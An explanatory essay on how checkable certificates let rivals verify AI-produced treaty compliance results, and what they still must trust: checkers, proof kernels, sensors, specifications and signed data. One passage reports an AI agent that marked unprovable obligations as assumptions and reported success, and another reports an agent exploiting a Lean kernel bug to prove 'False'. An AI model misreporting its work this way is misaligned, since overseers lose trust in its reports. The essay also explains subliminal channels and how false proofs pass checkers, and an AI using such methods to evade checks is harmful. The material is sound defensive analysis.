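# How checkable certificates shift trust onto sensors, data provenance and specifications

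## What does a checkable certificate prove, and what must be trusted besides?

Many arms control agreements provide for verification. One state declares what it owns or does, and another state, or an inspectorate acting for several, tries to find out whether the declaration is true. A capable AI system could analyse much of the resulting data, but rivals would then have reason to suspect the system too, since neither side can look inside a large AI system and rule out that the other has built it to give false answers.

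Computer science has a partial remedy that predates today's AI systems. A program can output a *certificate* with its answer, which is data that lets a small, simple program confirm that the answer follows from the input. The system that produces the answer and the certificate is the *prover*. Here it is usually a capable AI, and nobody needs to trust it. The small program that accepts or rejects the certificate is the *checker*. It uses a *specification*, a formal statement that stands in for the treaty's words.

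The terms *host* and *monitor* come from the engineers who design treaty inspections. In *Criteria for Comparative Evaluations of Treaty Verification Monitoring Systems*, Brotz, Waterworth and colleagues (2017) call the party trying to demonstrate its compliance the host, and the party trying to confirm it the monitor. They judge a monitoring system from each party's side, assuming that the other may be acting dishonestly. The monitor, for instance, may be trying to learn secrets. To be useful between rivals, a certificate has to hold up even if either party is dishonest.

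Arms control engineers also speak of "certification". MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, use the word for the host's own check that a measuring system protects sensitive information. This check, *host certification*, is unrelated to certificates in the sense above.

### Certifying algorithms

An engineer assigning frequencies to radio masts must give different frequencies to any two masts that interfere with each other, and may want to know whether two frequencies are enough. The problem can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each mast and a line (an edge) for each interfering pair. Two frequencies are enough if the points can be coloured red and blue so that every edge joins a red point to a blue one. An ordinary program reads the graph and outputs yes or no. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010),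 in *Certifying Algorithms*, doubt that this output gives the user any information about the graph, because the user cannot tell a correct answer from one caused by a bug.

A certifying algorithm outputs evidence along with its answer. Suppose the question is whether the points of a graph can be coloured red and blue so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. If the answer is yes, the algorithm supplies the colouring. If the answer is no, it supplies an odd cycle, which is a closed chain with an odd number of edges. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) works through a cycle of five points that runs a, b, c, d, e and back to a. If a is red, then b must be blue, c red, d blue and e red. But an edge joins e to a, so they can't both be red. The graph therefore can't be coloured with two colours, whatever colours its other points get.

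The checker has to confirm only that the chain closes, that it has an odd number of edges, and that each edge is in the graph. The user needs to understand only that a graph containing an odd cycle cannot be coloured with two colours. The user does not need to know how the program found the cycle, or the converse theorem that every graph that cannot be coloured with two colours contains an odd cycle.

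The idea entered practical software because of a bug. In 1991 LEDA, a library of algorithms, gained a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher, who were building the library, a graph that the test had declared non-planar, together with a drawing of it without crossings. They took some days to find the bug, and concluded that a program should justify each answer in a form its user can easily check. The checkers are much shorter than the modules they check. McConnell and colleagues count 900 lines for LEDA's planarity module and 130 for its checkers. For a module that pairs off as many points of a graph as possible, they count 280 lines, and 26 for its checker.

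*Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a survey article, says that certificates transfer trust from a complex, unverified program to a simple, verified one. It also points out that the certificate depends only on the specification, so one checker works for every prover. This matters between rivals because the host could run its own AI on the treaty data, keep the system secret and replace it every month without weakening the monitor's check. McConnell and colleagues observe that even if someone has tampered with the program, the user still has a correct answer if its certificate passes.

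### What the proof takes as given

Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, put the guarantee into one line, which they call the witness property:

φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y)

Here x is the input, y the answer and w the certificate, or witness. The precondition φ(x) is what the input must satisfy for the question to make sense. W(x, y, w) is the test the checker runs, and ψ(x, y) is the specification. In words, if the input x meets its precondition and the checker accepts (x, y, w), then y satisfies the specification for x.

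A certificate proves a result only if the assumptions behind the proof hold. Binary search, for example, looks up a number in a sorted list by checking the middle entry and discarding half the list each time. When the number is missing, the program can prove it with two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger than the number, because a sorted list has no room for it anywhere else. If the program searches for 7 in the unsorted list 7, 3, 8, it checks the middle entry, 3, goes right, finds 8, and reports that 7 is absent, with 3 and 8 as its certificate. The checker confirms that 3 and 8 are neighbours and that 7 lies between them in size, so it accepts the certificate even though 7 is the first entry. Neither program has a bug, but the proof is valid only for sorted lists, and neither program checked that the list was sorted.

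The monitor can conclude little from a rejection. The certificate may be faulty even though the answer is right, or the input may have broken its precondition. Under a treaty, a failed check is therefore a reason to ask for another certificate, but not yet evidence of a violation.

The formula also contains nothing about the radio masts themselves, because each letter in it stands for data or for a statement about data. If the surveyor recorded interference between two masts where there was none, the program may find an odd cycle that includes the false edge. The certificate will then correctly prove that two frequencies are not enough for the graph on file, even though they might be enough for the actual masts.

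### A hall of 10,000 chips

A hypothetical treaty covers a hall of 10,000 AI chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. The treaty lets the host use at most 2 × 10^25 operations for training AI models there in any quarter. Running all the chips at full speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would produce about 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so the cap allows roughly a quarter of the hall's capacity for training. The host may use the rest for other work, such as answering users' queries.

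Real proposals are similar. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) targets large training runs, but describes this as a proxy for a better rule, an outright ban on dangerous AI, which cannot be written because too little is known about the dangers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses sensors, such as power meters, that a monitor could use to estimate a data centre's total computing and compare it with the uses the host has declared.

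In the invented hall, sensors on the racks record the operations and sign their readings with cryptographic keys. The host's AI uses the treaty's definitions to sort the quarter's readings into training and other work, then outputs a training total of 1.9 × 10^25 operations with a certificate. The certificate is like a ledger that gives the clause under which each reading counts or does not count and keeps a running total. The checker goes through the ledger line by line and accepts the total, which is 5 per cent under the cap.

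If every sensor reads 10 per cent low, the true total is 1.9 × 10^25 divided by 0.9, or about 2.1 × 10^25, and the host has broken the treaty. The certificate still checks, because every signature is valid, every line of the ledger follows from the readings, and the sum is right. Any under-reading of more than 5 per cent would have the same result.

Provers can certify their inputs too, up to a point. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm strongly certifying if it proves either that its answer is right or that the input violated the precondition, and shows which. In the hall, the checker could confirm that the file holds one reading from each sensor for each minute. But the file alone cannot establish whether those readings are accurate. The hall could produce the same file, bit for bit, with accurate sensors and 1.9 × 10^25 training operations as with sensors that read low and 2.1 ×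 10^25 operations. The checker receives only x, y and w, so it must reach the same verdict in both cases, however the prover, certificate and checker are designed.

### From "the certificate checks" to "the state complied"

To get from the accepted certificate to a conclusion about the host, the monitor needs six further premises.

1. The checker is sound: it accepts only certificates that prove their answers.
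2. The readings arrived unaltered.
3. The sensor reports what is in front of it.
4. What is in front of the sensor is the declared thing, and has been throughout.
5. The specification says what the parties agreed.
6. Nothing relevant lies outside the covered sites.

Together these make up the *trusted base*, which is everything besides an accepted certificate that must hold for the conclusion about the world to be true. The prover is not part of it, so the monitor does not need to trust the AI's training data, its developer or the machine it ran on.

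Computer scientists have worked hardest on the premise that the checker is sound. Even short checkers have contained errors, but this is the only one of the six premises that a mathematical proof could largely settle.

Whether the readings arrive unaltered depends partly on where the checker gets its copy. McConnell and colleagues warn that a program could tamper with its input, and advise that the checker keep a private copy out of the program's reach, or else prevent or monitor any changes. In the hall, the checker should read the file that the sensors signed, never a version that the host's AI passes on. Even without tampering, a proof can be about the wrong input. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, tested Sundance, a solver that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. An input file for such a solver may state a condition and later withdraw it. Sundance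 ignored the withdrawals, found a contradiction that existed only among withdrawn conditions, and output a proof of it. Philipp's formally verified checker correctly accepted the proof as valid, but it was for a different problem from the one in the file. His remedy is to tie the certificate to the input as the checker itself reads it from the file.

In the case of the low sensors, only the third of the six premises fails. Arms control engineers have long treated this as a separate problem. MacArthur and colleagues quote a 2001 United States government task force, which defined authentication as the process by which the monitor gains "appropriate confidence" that the reported information reflects the true state of the monitored item. Someone must judge how much confidence is appropriate, and a certificate does not help the monitor make that judgement.

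A sensor can also give accurate readings of the wrong object. Suppose the host moves a few dozen sensors from busy racks to idle ones for three weeks and then moves them back. Each reading is accurate for the rack the sensor is measuring and each signature is valid, but the total is too low. To rule this out, the monitor needs a record of where each sensor and each rack was throughout the quarter, which cannot be computed from the readings.

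The specification can be wrong even when every measurement is right. In the textbook example, a specification for sorting requires only that the output list be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and outputs 1, 2, 3 satisfies it, and a checker will confirm this. The specification must also require that the output contain the same elements as the input. In the hall, the treaty's negotiators may have meant "training" to include the computing that produces artificial training data. If the formal definition leaves that out, the host's AI can label a large part of the quarter's work "other", and the ledger will still pass the check.

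People who build certificates for AI systems readily acknowledge that a valid proof does not guarantee that the specification is right. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes a pipeline in which AI components analyse patent claims and a proof checker of about 5,000 lines verifies the result. It claims that trusting the checker is enough to establish that the proofs are valid, but not that the analysis is legally correct. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes certificates that an AI agent's action stayed inside a permitted folder, and notes that a human wrote the definition of "inside" and may have written it badly. If *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is right that in an open and changing world nobody can in general certify that stated requirements match what people want, later versions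 of these systems will have the same limitation.

A certificate about declared sites cannot show that the host has no undeclared ones, however good its proof. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking the declared uses.

Software engineers use a narrower notion of what remains trusted, so their optimism does not carry over to treaties. Philipp lists what must still be trusted in his own system, in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs. The list includes the specifications, a proof assistant's core, several compilers and the programs that read input files, but no longer the solvers or the agents' code and reports. "Zero trust moves trust; it does not remove it," he writes. But his analysis expressly excludes attacks on the hardware, and his inputs are logical formulas, so he has no sensors that might read low. A treaty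 monitor must trust everything on Philipp's list that bears on the checker, as well as the hardware and sensors in the hall.

Suppose the monitor is 95 per cent sure of each of the six premises and treats them as independent. The probability that all six hold is then about 74 per cent, and proving the checker flawless would raise it to about 77 per cent. These numbers are made up, and independence is doubtful, because a host that tampers with sensors may well have a hidden hall too. A premise can also fail without the host having broken the treaty. For example, sensors that read 10 per cent high would make an honest host look worse than it is. Still, with odds like these, the monitor's next hour is better spent on the sensors in the hall than on the checker.

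## Does the checker itself have to be trusted?

The 95 per cent for the checker was a guess, and rivals can raise it more easily than the other figures because they don't have to share a checker. A certificate is a file, so each side can have a copy. The two governments need to agree only on the file's format and the rules for a valid certificate. The monitor's programmers can then write a checker from those rules, compile it with their own tools and run it on their own computers. The host's programmers can do the same, and so can a third state that trusts neither government.

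The monitor worries that a checker will accept a false total, while the host worries that one will reject a true total and put the host under suspicion. If their two checkers disagree, engineers from both sides can find the first ledger line where the verdicts differ and look up the rule for it, without sharing source code.

If each side uses its own checker, neither has to trust the other's software. Each side still has to trust its own programmers, compiler and chips, and both have to trust the logic behind the rules.

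### The logic and the kernel

The rules for the ledger are arithmetic and a list of treaty clauses. A treaty may also need certificates for broader claims, such as the claim that the software in a sensor never drops a reading. No list of test runs can establish this, since the next run may differ from all of them, but a proof can. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to find a property that holds at the start, still holds after every step of the program, and rules out the failure. For the sensor, the property might be that the number of stored readings equals the number of minutes elapsed. Both start at zero and each minute adds one to both, so they stay equal for as long as the sensor runs.

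Engineers write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program for building and checking formal proofs. Lean, a widely used one, has a core program called the *kernel* that checks the finished proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, calls the kernel the smallest and most trusted part. A human or an AI can write the proof by any means, because the kernel checks every step.

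According to Kang and Kim, a safety proof depends on four conditions. Two are that the checker is sound and that the logic is consistent, meaning that it cannot prove both a statement and its opposite. The other two concern the definitions and the match between the program on paper and the system in use, which fall under other premises.

For claims of this kind, the logic only needs to be consistent. Suppose someone has proved that the sensor never drops a reading, but in one run it drops one at minute 4,000. Anyone could replay that run step by step, and the logic can prove the outcome of any finite run. It would then prove both that the sensor never drops a reading and that it does, so it would be inconsistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that no consistent logic with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Rivals therefore have to rely on the experience of mathematicians,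 who have used such logics for decades without finding a contradiction. This is the least worrying item in the trusted base, since neither state could have planted a flaw in arithmetic.

The kernel is more of a worry because it is a program, and a longer one than the checkers for single problems. The proof checker in the patent pipeline is nearly forty times as long as LEDA's planarity checker because it must handle any statement in its logic, not just one question about graphs. Much depends on programs of this kind. More than 9,000 code repositories depend on Lean (Lean, 2026), and the verified checkers that Philipp describes handle single proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, which nobody could read.

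A checker can be longer than the program it checks. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives a sorting program with 10 lines of pseudocode and a checker with 14, but it proves the checker correct.

### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Errors in verified software used to turn up mostly at its edges. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. Each had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code, and its developers had proved central parts of it correct. The study found 16 bugs:

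| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code joining the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One passage of the study mentions four bugs in the tools, but its list has three, which is the number that fits the total of 16. The researchers found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of looking, which is good evidence that proof works. Users and developers of four comparable systems without proofs had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year.

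The worst of the tool bugs was in IronFleet's build program, which ran the verifier and checked its output for errors. When the verifier's prover crashed, the output contained a summary listing no errors, followed by a message that the prover had crashed. The build program stopped reading after the summary and reported that the code had passed, even if the code asserted something false. A treaty checker must therefore treat a crash, a missing line or an interrupted run as a rejection.

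In the joining code, Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not guard against a client putting them inside a command, so a client could slip in extra commands. Philipp encountered a similar fault in 2026. Reviewers examined part of his system's specification in six rounds, and four failed, although the project's own validator reported full success each time. In the fourth, a reviewer wrote a symbol that the trusted file reader split up in one way and the checker's parser in another, and the system reported a spurious result as both validated and certified.

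Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes and did not examine the core of the verifiers, the operating system or the hardware. Their results therefore give little reason to think that proof kernels were sound.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

In July 2026, users with AI assistance began to find holes in Lean's kernel. A release note of 22 July from Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding one such bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", a statement that is never true and from which every other statement follows. The attack worked only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and it did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

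With the next bug, a false proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Ramana Kumar published the proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, on 25 July. According to the conjecture, halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1 eventually. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian-links, excerpts the Lean developers' explanation of how the proof passed both kernels. To process certain nested definitions, Lean's kernel rewrote them in a simpler form, which dropped any parameter that a definition mentioned but never used, before the kernel had checked it. Nanoda did check such parameters, but it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The proof had an expression of that kind in a parameter that Lean's kernel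 dropped, so neither kernel caught the error.

Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug because its code for these definitions was ported from the official code. Two rivals should therefore each write their own checker from the agreed rules, never from the other's program.

Suppose each of two checkers has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a hole that the prover can find. If the chances are independent, the chance that both do is 1 in 400, and the prover must still devise a single certificate that passes through both holes. Kumar's case shows that one certificate can do this. It also shows how independence can fail, since he could not rule out that the AI had seen the public report of the nanoda bug. A second checker is a strong defence if its owner keeps it up to date, but a state that publishes a bug before its own inspectors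 have installed the fix shows a hostile prover one of the two holes it needs.

In September, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three more soundness issues found with AI adversarial testing, along with extra defensive checks. Kang and Kim add that OpenAI had reported the issues and that one of its agents had used one of them to prove "False" in two different ways.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) treats these events as proof of a regress in which somebody has to check the checker, then the program that checks the checker. It adds that a single false statement in a core library makes everything provable. The paper is right that no kernel guarantees absolute correctness, and this is not unique to Lean. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a reaction to the Collatz affair, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

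For a treaty, however, the regress is less damaging because a false certificate stays on file. When someone corrects the checker, the monitor can rerun it on every certificate since the treaty began, and the false one will fail. A host that cheats by exploiting a kernel bug therefore needs the bug to stay undiscovered for as long as the treaty matters. The monitor can also have its own AI look for bugs in the checker before the treaty starts. It doesn't have to trust the AI, because a proof of "False" that the checker accepts is enough to show a bug. If the AI finds nothing, the monitor learns less, since the AI may have missed a bug or concealed one.

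### Proofs that slip past the kernel

Other false proofs pass without any fault in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a fault in a low-level function for cutting up strings. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a proof by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B that compiled with a step left unproved. An interface bug in an old version of Lean hid the omission, which the researchers found by having Lean list the axioms the proof used.

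An AI can also set itself less to prove than it should. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software and met 49,280 proof obligations, the statements that a verification tool requires to be proved. Early in the project, an agent could not prove some obligations, so it marked them as assumptions and reported success, but a human reviewer caught this.

Strict checking deals with most of this. *h1* (2026), a paper on AI theorem proving, requires a separate program to replay the final proof through the kernel, compare the theorem with the original statement, and reject any axiom outside a list of three. It also forbids letting Lean run compiled code and accept the answer as proven, since the proof would then depend on the compiler as well as the kernel. Treaty partners could adopt the same rules and list the permitted axioms in an annex.

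### Compilers and chips

A proof that a checker is correct is usually about its source code, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. Philipp's security software goes through an unverified compiler, so a compiler error could undo a guarantee that holds for the source. Verified compilers are better but can still have bugs. Fonseca and colleagues cite earlier tests of 11 compilers that found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a formally verified compiler.

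Every program also depends on a runtime, the code that manages its memory and files. In April 2026 the blog kirancodes.me reported that an error in Lean's runtime could let a 156-byte ZIP file make a program verified in Lean write beyond its allotted memory. Lean's developers have rewritten most of the system in Lean, but the kernel and runtime are still written in C and C++, so the trusted base still includes a C++ compiler.

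Short checkers help here too. McConnell and colleagues note that a checker usually has less computing to do than the program it checks, so it can be written in a slower language with an exactly defined meaning. If the hall has 200 sensors that each record one reading a minute, a quarter's ledger has about 26 million lines. An old processor with no network connection could check it within a day. The monitor could compile its checker with two unrelated compilers, run it on chips from different makers and compare the results. A back door could then fool the monitor only if it existed in every one of those chips and recognised a program that its designers had never seen.

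### Proofs that hide the data

So far the monitor has held all the readings, and the host may object, since they reveal how busy each rack is. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The host could use one to prove that its signed readings add up to a training total below the cap, while showing the monitor neither the readings nor the total. (Zero-knowledge measurements of warheads depend on physical devices and are a separate matter.)

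Relying on a compact zero-knowledge proof requires more trust than checking the ledger directly. A ledger that breaks the rules fails a direct check however much computing power the prover has. But most compact zero-knowledge proofs are convincing only if the prover cannot solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding two files with the same cryptographic fingerprint. A state that had secretly learned to solve the relevant problem could prove false totals, and a large quantum computer would break the assumptions behind some of these schemes. Some schemes also start from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. The host and monitor can generate these numbers jointly, so that nobody can forge proofs this way if at least one of them destroys its share. The monitor then needs to trust only itself to destroy its share.

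The statement can also be encoded wrongly. Programmers must translate "the training total is below the cap" into equations, usually in arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, as a clock does at 12. Suppose they require each reading to equal its training part plus its other part, but forget to require that neither part exceed the reading. For a small example, let the prime be 101 and the cap 12 units, and let the hall have two readings of 10 units, all of it training. For the first reading, the host enters 10 and 0. For the second, it enters 96 and 15, which add up to 111 and wrap around to 10, as required. The two training parts, 10 and 96, add up to 106 and wrap around to 5, so the proof is accepted although the true total of 20 is above the cap. In an open ledger, anyone would notice 96 units of training in a reading of 10, but here the proof hides the numbers.

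Developers use automatic solvers to search for such omissions, but the solvers also have bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports that a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver for this purpose, could invalidate the verification of zero-knowledge programs. The two sides should therefore write separate sets of equations from the treaty's rules, each working independently, and look for cases where the two sets differ.

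### How safe can rivals make the first premise?

Krentsel and colleagues hold that the gap between a specification and what a checker accepts can in principle close completely if the proof system and its kernel are correct. For a ledger, rivals can come close to that. A monitor could reasonably have well over 99 per cent confidence in a checker of a few hundred lines, written twice by people who distrust each other and run on different machines. Claims about software need a general proof kernel, and after the summer of 2026 a careful monitor would have less confidence than that in a single kernel and insist on at least two. Zero-knowledge proofs deserve the most caution, because errors in the encoding are hard to see and the cryptographic assumptions could fail without anyone noticing.

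When negotiators draft the rules, they should follow this ranking and ask for a ledger wherever one will do, for a formal proof only where the claim covers every possible run of a program, and for a zero-knowledge proof only where the host will not release the data. Even a short ledger checker needs code to read the file, and both Philipp's reviewers and Fonseca and colleagues found serious errors in such code. Before the treaty enters into force, each side should test the other's file format with inputs designed to make two honest checkers disagree.

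## What does a signature on sensor data prove?

Two sound checkers will still give the wrong verdict if someone altered the readings on their way to the file. *Data authentication* is meant to detect such changes. A device uses a secret key to compute a digital signature for each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signature was made with that secret key and that nobody has changed the reading since.

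Much of the theory comes from Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In the early 1970s, Sandia was working on seismic stations to check whether the Soviet Union was obeying a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The sensors would sit unattended in boreholes on Soviet territory, and the Soviets would handle the data before it reached the Americans.

### What each side feared

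Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* describes two demands that were hard to meet together. The United States needed to be sure that the host could not replace the record of an explosion with a record of quiet ground. The Soviet Union needed to be able to read everything the station sent, because otherwise the station could transmit information the treaty did not cover.

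Military practice at the time met only the American demand. The sender added a secret code word to the message and encrypted them together, so nobody could cut off the code word and attach it to a forgery. The receiver decrypted the message and checked for the code word. The encryption also hid the message from everyone else, including the host.

The only ciphers available for the project in 1972 used the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise. The station would send its data in readable form, followed by a short encrypted code computed from the entire message. Any change to the data would require a different code, which the host could not compute without the key. After each transmission, the monitor would give the host the key so that the host could recompute the code and confirm that it hid nothing. Until then, the host would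 have to take the code on trust. Using a new key for each short block of data would reduce the wait to roughly the delay of a two-way satellite link. The wait could not fall to zero, because a host that had the key in advance could forge readings.

Public-key cryptography removed the wait. The station would encrypt its data with a secret key, and the host would get a different key that could decrypt messages but not create them, so it could read each message before letting it leave the country. Each message would also contain the station's number, the date, the time and a message number, and the monitor would accept it only if these were as expected. If the host resent an old recording of quiet ground, the date and message number would be wrong.

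The expected details also determine how hard it is to forge a message by guessing. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a message with 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeroes. If the host makes up an encrypted message at random, the chance that it decrypts to something ending in 16 zeroes is 1 in 65,536 (2^16). Each additional expected bit halves the chance.

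### Convincing a third party

The monitor could now be sure that a reading was genuine, but it could not prove this to anyone else. It knew the station's secret key, so it could have forged the reading itself. This might not matter if the monitor planned to respond alone. Simmons recalls that the United States did so in 1962, when it resumed atmospheric tests because the Soviet Union had broken a joint moratorium the year before. But if the monitor wanted to take its case to the United Nations, the host could say that the monitor had invented the evidence, and the monitor could not disprove it.

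With a shared key, everyone who can check a message can also forge one. Designers of inspections still have to choose between shared-key codes and digital signatures. Mukhortova compares the two for sending inspection data, in a poster for a conference of the test-ban treaty's organisation. The poster lists as an optional requirement that inspectors cannot later deny having submitted the data.

Simmons and his colleagues considered making a single key from contributions by the host, the monitor and an arbiter, so that none of them would know the whole key. The idea was logically sound, but they dropped it because of practical difficulties with trusting the equipment. Instead, they linked three signing units. Each party would build its own unit, keep its key secret and share the matching public key with the others. For example, the monitor's unit might sign the data, the arbiter's unit sign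 the monitor's output, and the host's unit sign the arbiter's output. A message would count as genuine only if all three signatures were valid.

The monitor could no longer forge a message, because it would lack two of the keys. The host could not disown a damaging message by publishing its own key and claiming that anyone might have used it, because a forger would still need the other two. Even if the host and the arbiter conspired, they could not deceive the monitor without its key. They could only leave it unable to convince outsiders, as it already was under the simpler scheme. The parties could also use different algorithms, so each would have to trust only the unit it had built.

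### Hidden bits in a readable message

Public keys also let the host read every message before it left, which seemed to answer the host's fear, but Simmons found a way to hide information in those messages. Suppose a cipher secretly has two encryption keys for one decryption key. Each message then has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever form the station sends, finds the seismic data it expected and lets the message through. But if the station and the monitor have agreed that one form means 0 and the other means 1, the monitor also receives a bit that isn't in the text. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*.

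In this version, the hidden bits make forgery easier. If the monitor uses 6 of the 16 authenticating bits for hidden messages, only 10 remain, and the chance that a random forgery succeeds rises from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 1,024. Hiding a message in the digital signatures that Simmons examined does not make forgery easier, because the signer can put the message in a number that is supposed to be random.

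A miniature version of one of these schemes, ElGamal's, uses the prime 23, the base 5 and the public key 10. The signature on a reading m is a pair of numbers, x and y. It is valid if 5^m and 10^x · x^y leave the same remainder when divided by 23. To sign, the station uses its secret key, 3, and a number r of its choice:

x = 5^r mod 23

m = 3x + r·y mod 22

Here "mod" means the remainder after division, and the station solves the second equation for y. If the reading is 9 and the station picks r = 5, the signature is (20, 3). If it picks r = 3, the signature is (10, 15). Both signatures are valid because both sides of the test, including 5^9, leave a remainder of 11. Anyone who knows the secret key can put the signature into the second equation and recover r, so the station can send the monitor a hidden message by choosing r. The host could find the secret key by trial and error with numbers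 this small, but when they are hundreds of digits long it has no practical way to find the key or to tell a chosen r from a random one.

In a full-sized ElGamal signature, the hidden message can be as long as the visible one. Simmons (1998) estimates in *The history of subliminal channels* that the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits. At 200 bits a minute, a station could send 36,000 hidden characters a day, or about 6,000 words. The host needs to know exactly what is inside the sealed package, because the signatures could carry data from an extra sensor.

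According to Simmons, the discovery came from a plan the United States was considering in 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify a silo, since 2^10 is 1,024. Klaus Schmeh raised doubts about this story in a 2018 post on ScienceBlogs. He could not work out the original method from Simmons's account, which was written some twenty years after the discovery and illustrated from notes that Simmons no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers doubted that SALT II, the arms treaty in Schmeh's version of the story, limited Minuteman missiles in this way. Simmons may have confused them with a later missile, the MX.

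These doubts are about the history, and the mathematics does not depend on it. In his 1985 paper, written much closer to the events, Simmons also describes the channel as a way to cheat in treaty verification systems, but he does not tell the missile story there.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, proposed that the host help make each signature. The station picks a random number and sends it to the host sealed. The host replies with its own random number. The station must multiply the two, use the product in the signature and unseal its number so that the host can check the result. Because the station commits to its number before seeing the host's, it cannot steer the product, and the host still cannot forge a signature. Desmedt acknowledges that a station could also hide information in its public key or in the timing of its transmissions, each of which needs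 a separate remedy.

A network of mutually suspicious states chose a signature scheme with a subliminal channel, a way to hide messages inside valid signatures. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes a worldwide monitoring project that began in 1999. The paper does not name the organisation, but the description fits the one that monitors the nuclear test ban. Several governments wanted the American Digital Signature Algorithm because its keys could, in principle, only sign and verify, and they did not want the network to spread technology for sending secret messages. Cryptographers had been discussing subliminal channels in this algorithm since at least 1993, when *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* was posted to a mailing list.

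### The assumption behind the "complete technical solution"

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, claims that the linked units satisfy every party at once. He says that no one can forge a reading undetected unless all the parties collude, and that arbiters can be logically persuaded that the data are authentic. In the abstract, he concludes that "a complete technical solution is in hand" for trustworthy verification of treaty compliance.

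His conclusion depends on an assumption, stated at the start, that a system for acquiring the data already exists and a cheat can only manipulate the data, for example by forging, altering or resending them. On that assumption his claim is largely justified, although the host still needs protection against hidden bits. Without it, a party that built its own signing unit still has no reason to trust the sensor, which all three units share. The units sign whatever number comes from the sensor, so if the host has tampered with it, all three will sign the false reading. The host can then present that reading, signed by the monitor and the arbiter, as evidence of its innocence.

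A valid signature therefore proves that someone or something used a particular key on a particular number, provided nobody has broken the signature scheme. J. M. Pollard broke one of the two schemes in Simmons's 1985 paper in the week after the conference where Simmons presented it. To conclude that the ground shook at a given time, the monitor must also know that the key is still only inside the device, that the device signs only what its sensor measures, and that the sensor measures correctly.

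Sandia's engineers used other safeguards alongside signatures. Omura, in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, says Simmons's seismometer has a tamper-proof module that creates the signatures. *Authenticated In-Plant Process Monitor*, which describes a later device for monitoring industrial plants, distinguishes threats to the data, which signatures "control", from threats to the system, which other safeguards only "minimize". Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, asks for tamper protection for the sensors in test-ban stations and authentication of the commands sent to the stations. Without that authentication, an intruder might command a station to stop recording.

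The distance between the sensor and the signing unit also matters, since someone could change the data anywhere along the cable between them. Crawford and Chadwick report that the network's designers wanted to sign each observation as close to its source as possible, but found this impractical at some sites. Some devices deep underground or under the sea could not produce a standard request to register their keys, so observers at the site had to read off the public key and send it to a central office, where several officials had to approve it. Other states then had to trust those observers and officials that a key belonged to a particular station.

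Ordinary computer security is another weak point. The Seismological Society of America's *Tests Reveal Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Common Seismological Equipment* (2021) reports insecure protocols and poor user authentication in seismic devices connected to the internet. An intruder who controls such a device may be able to change its readings before it signs them.

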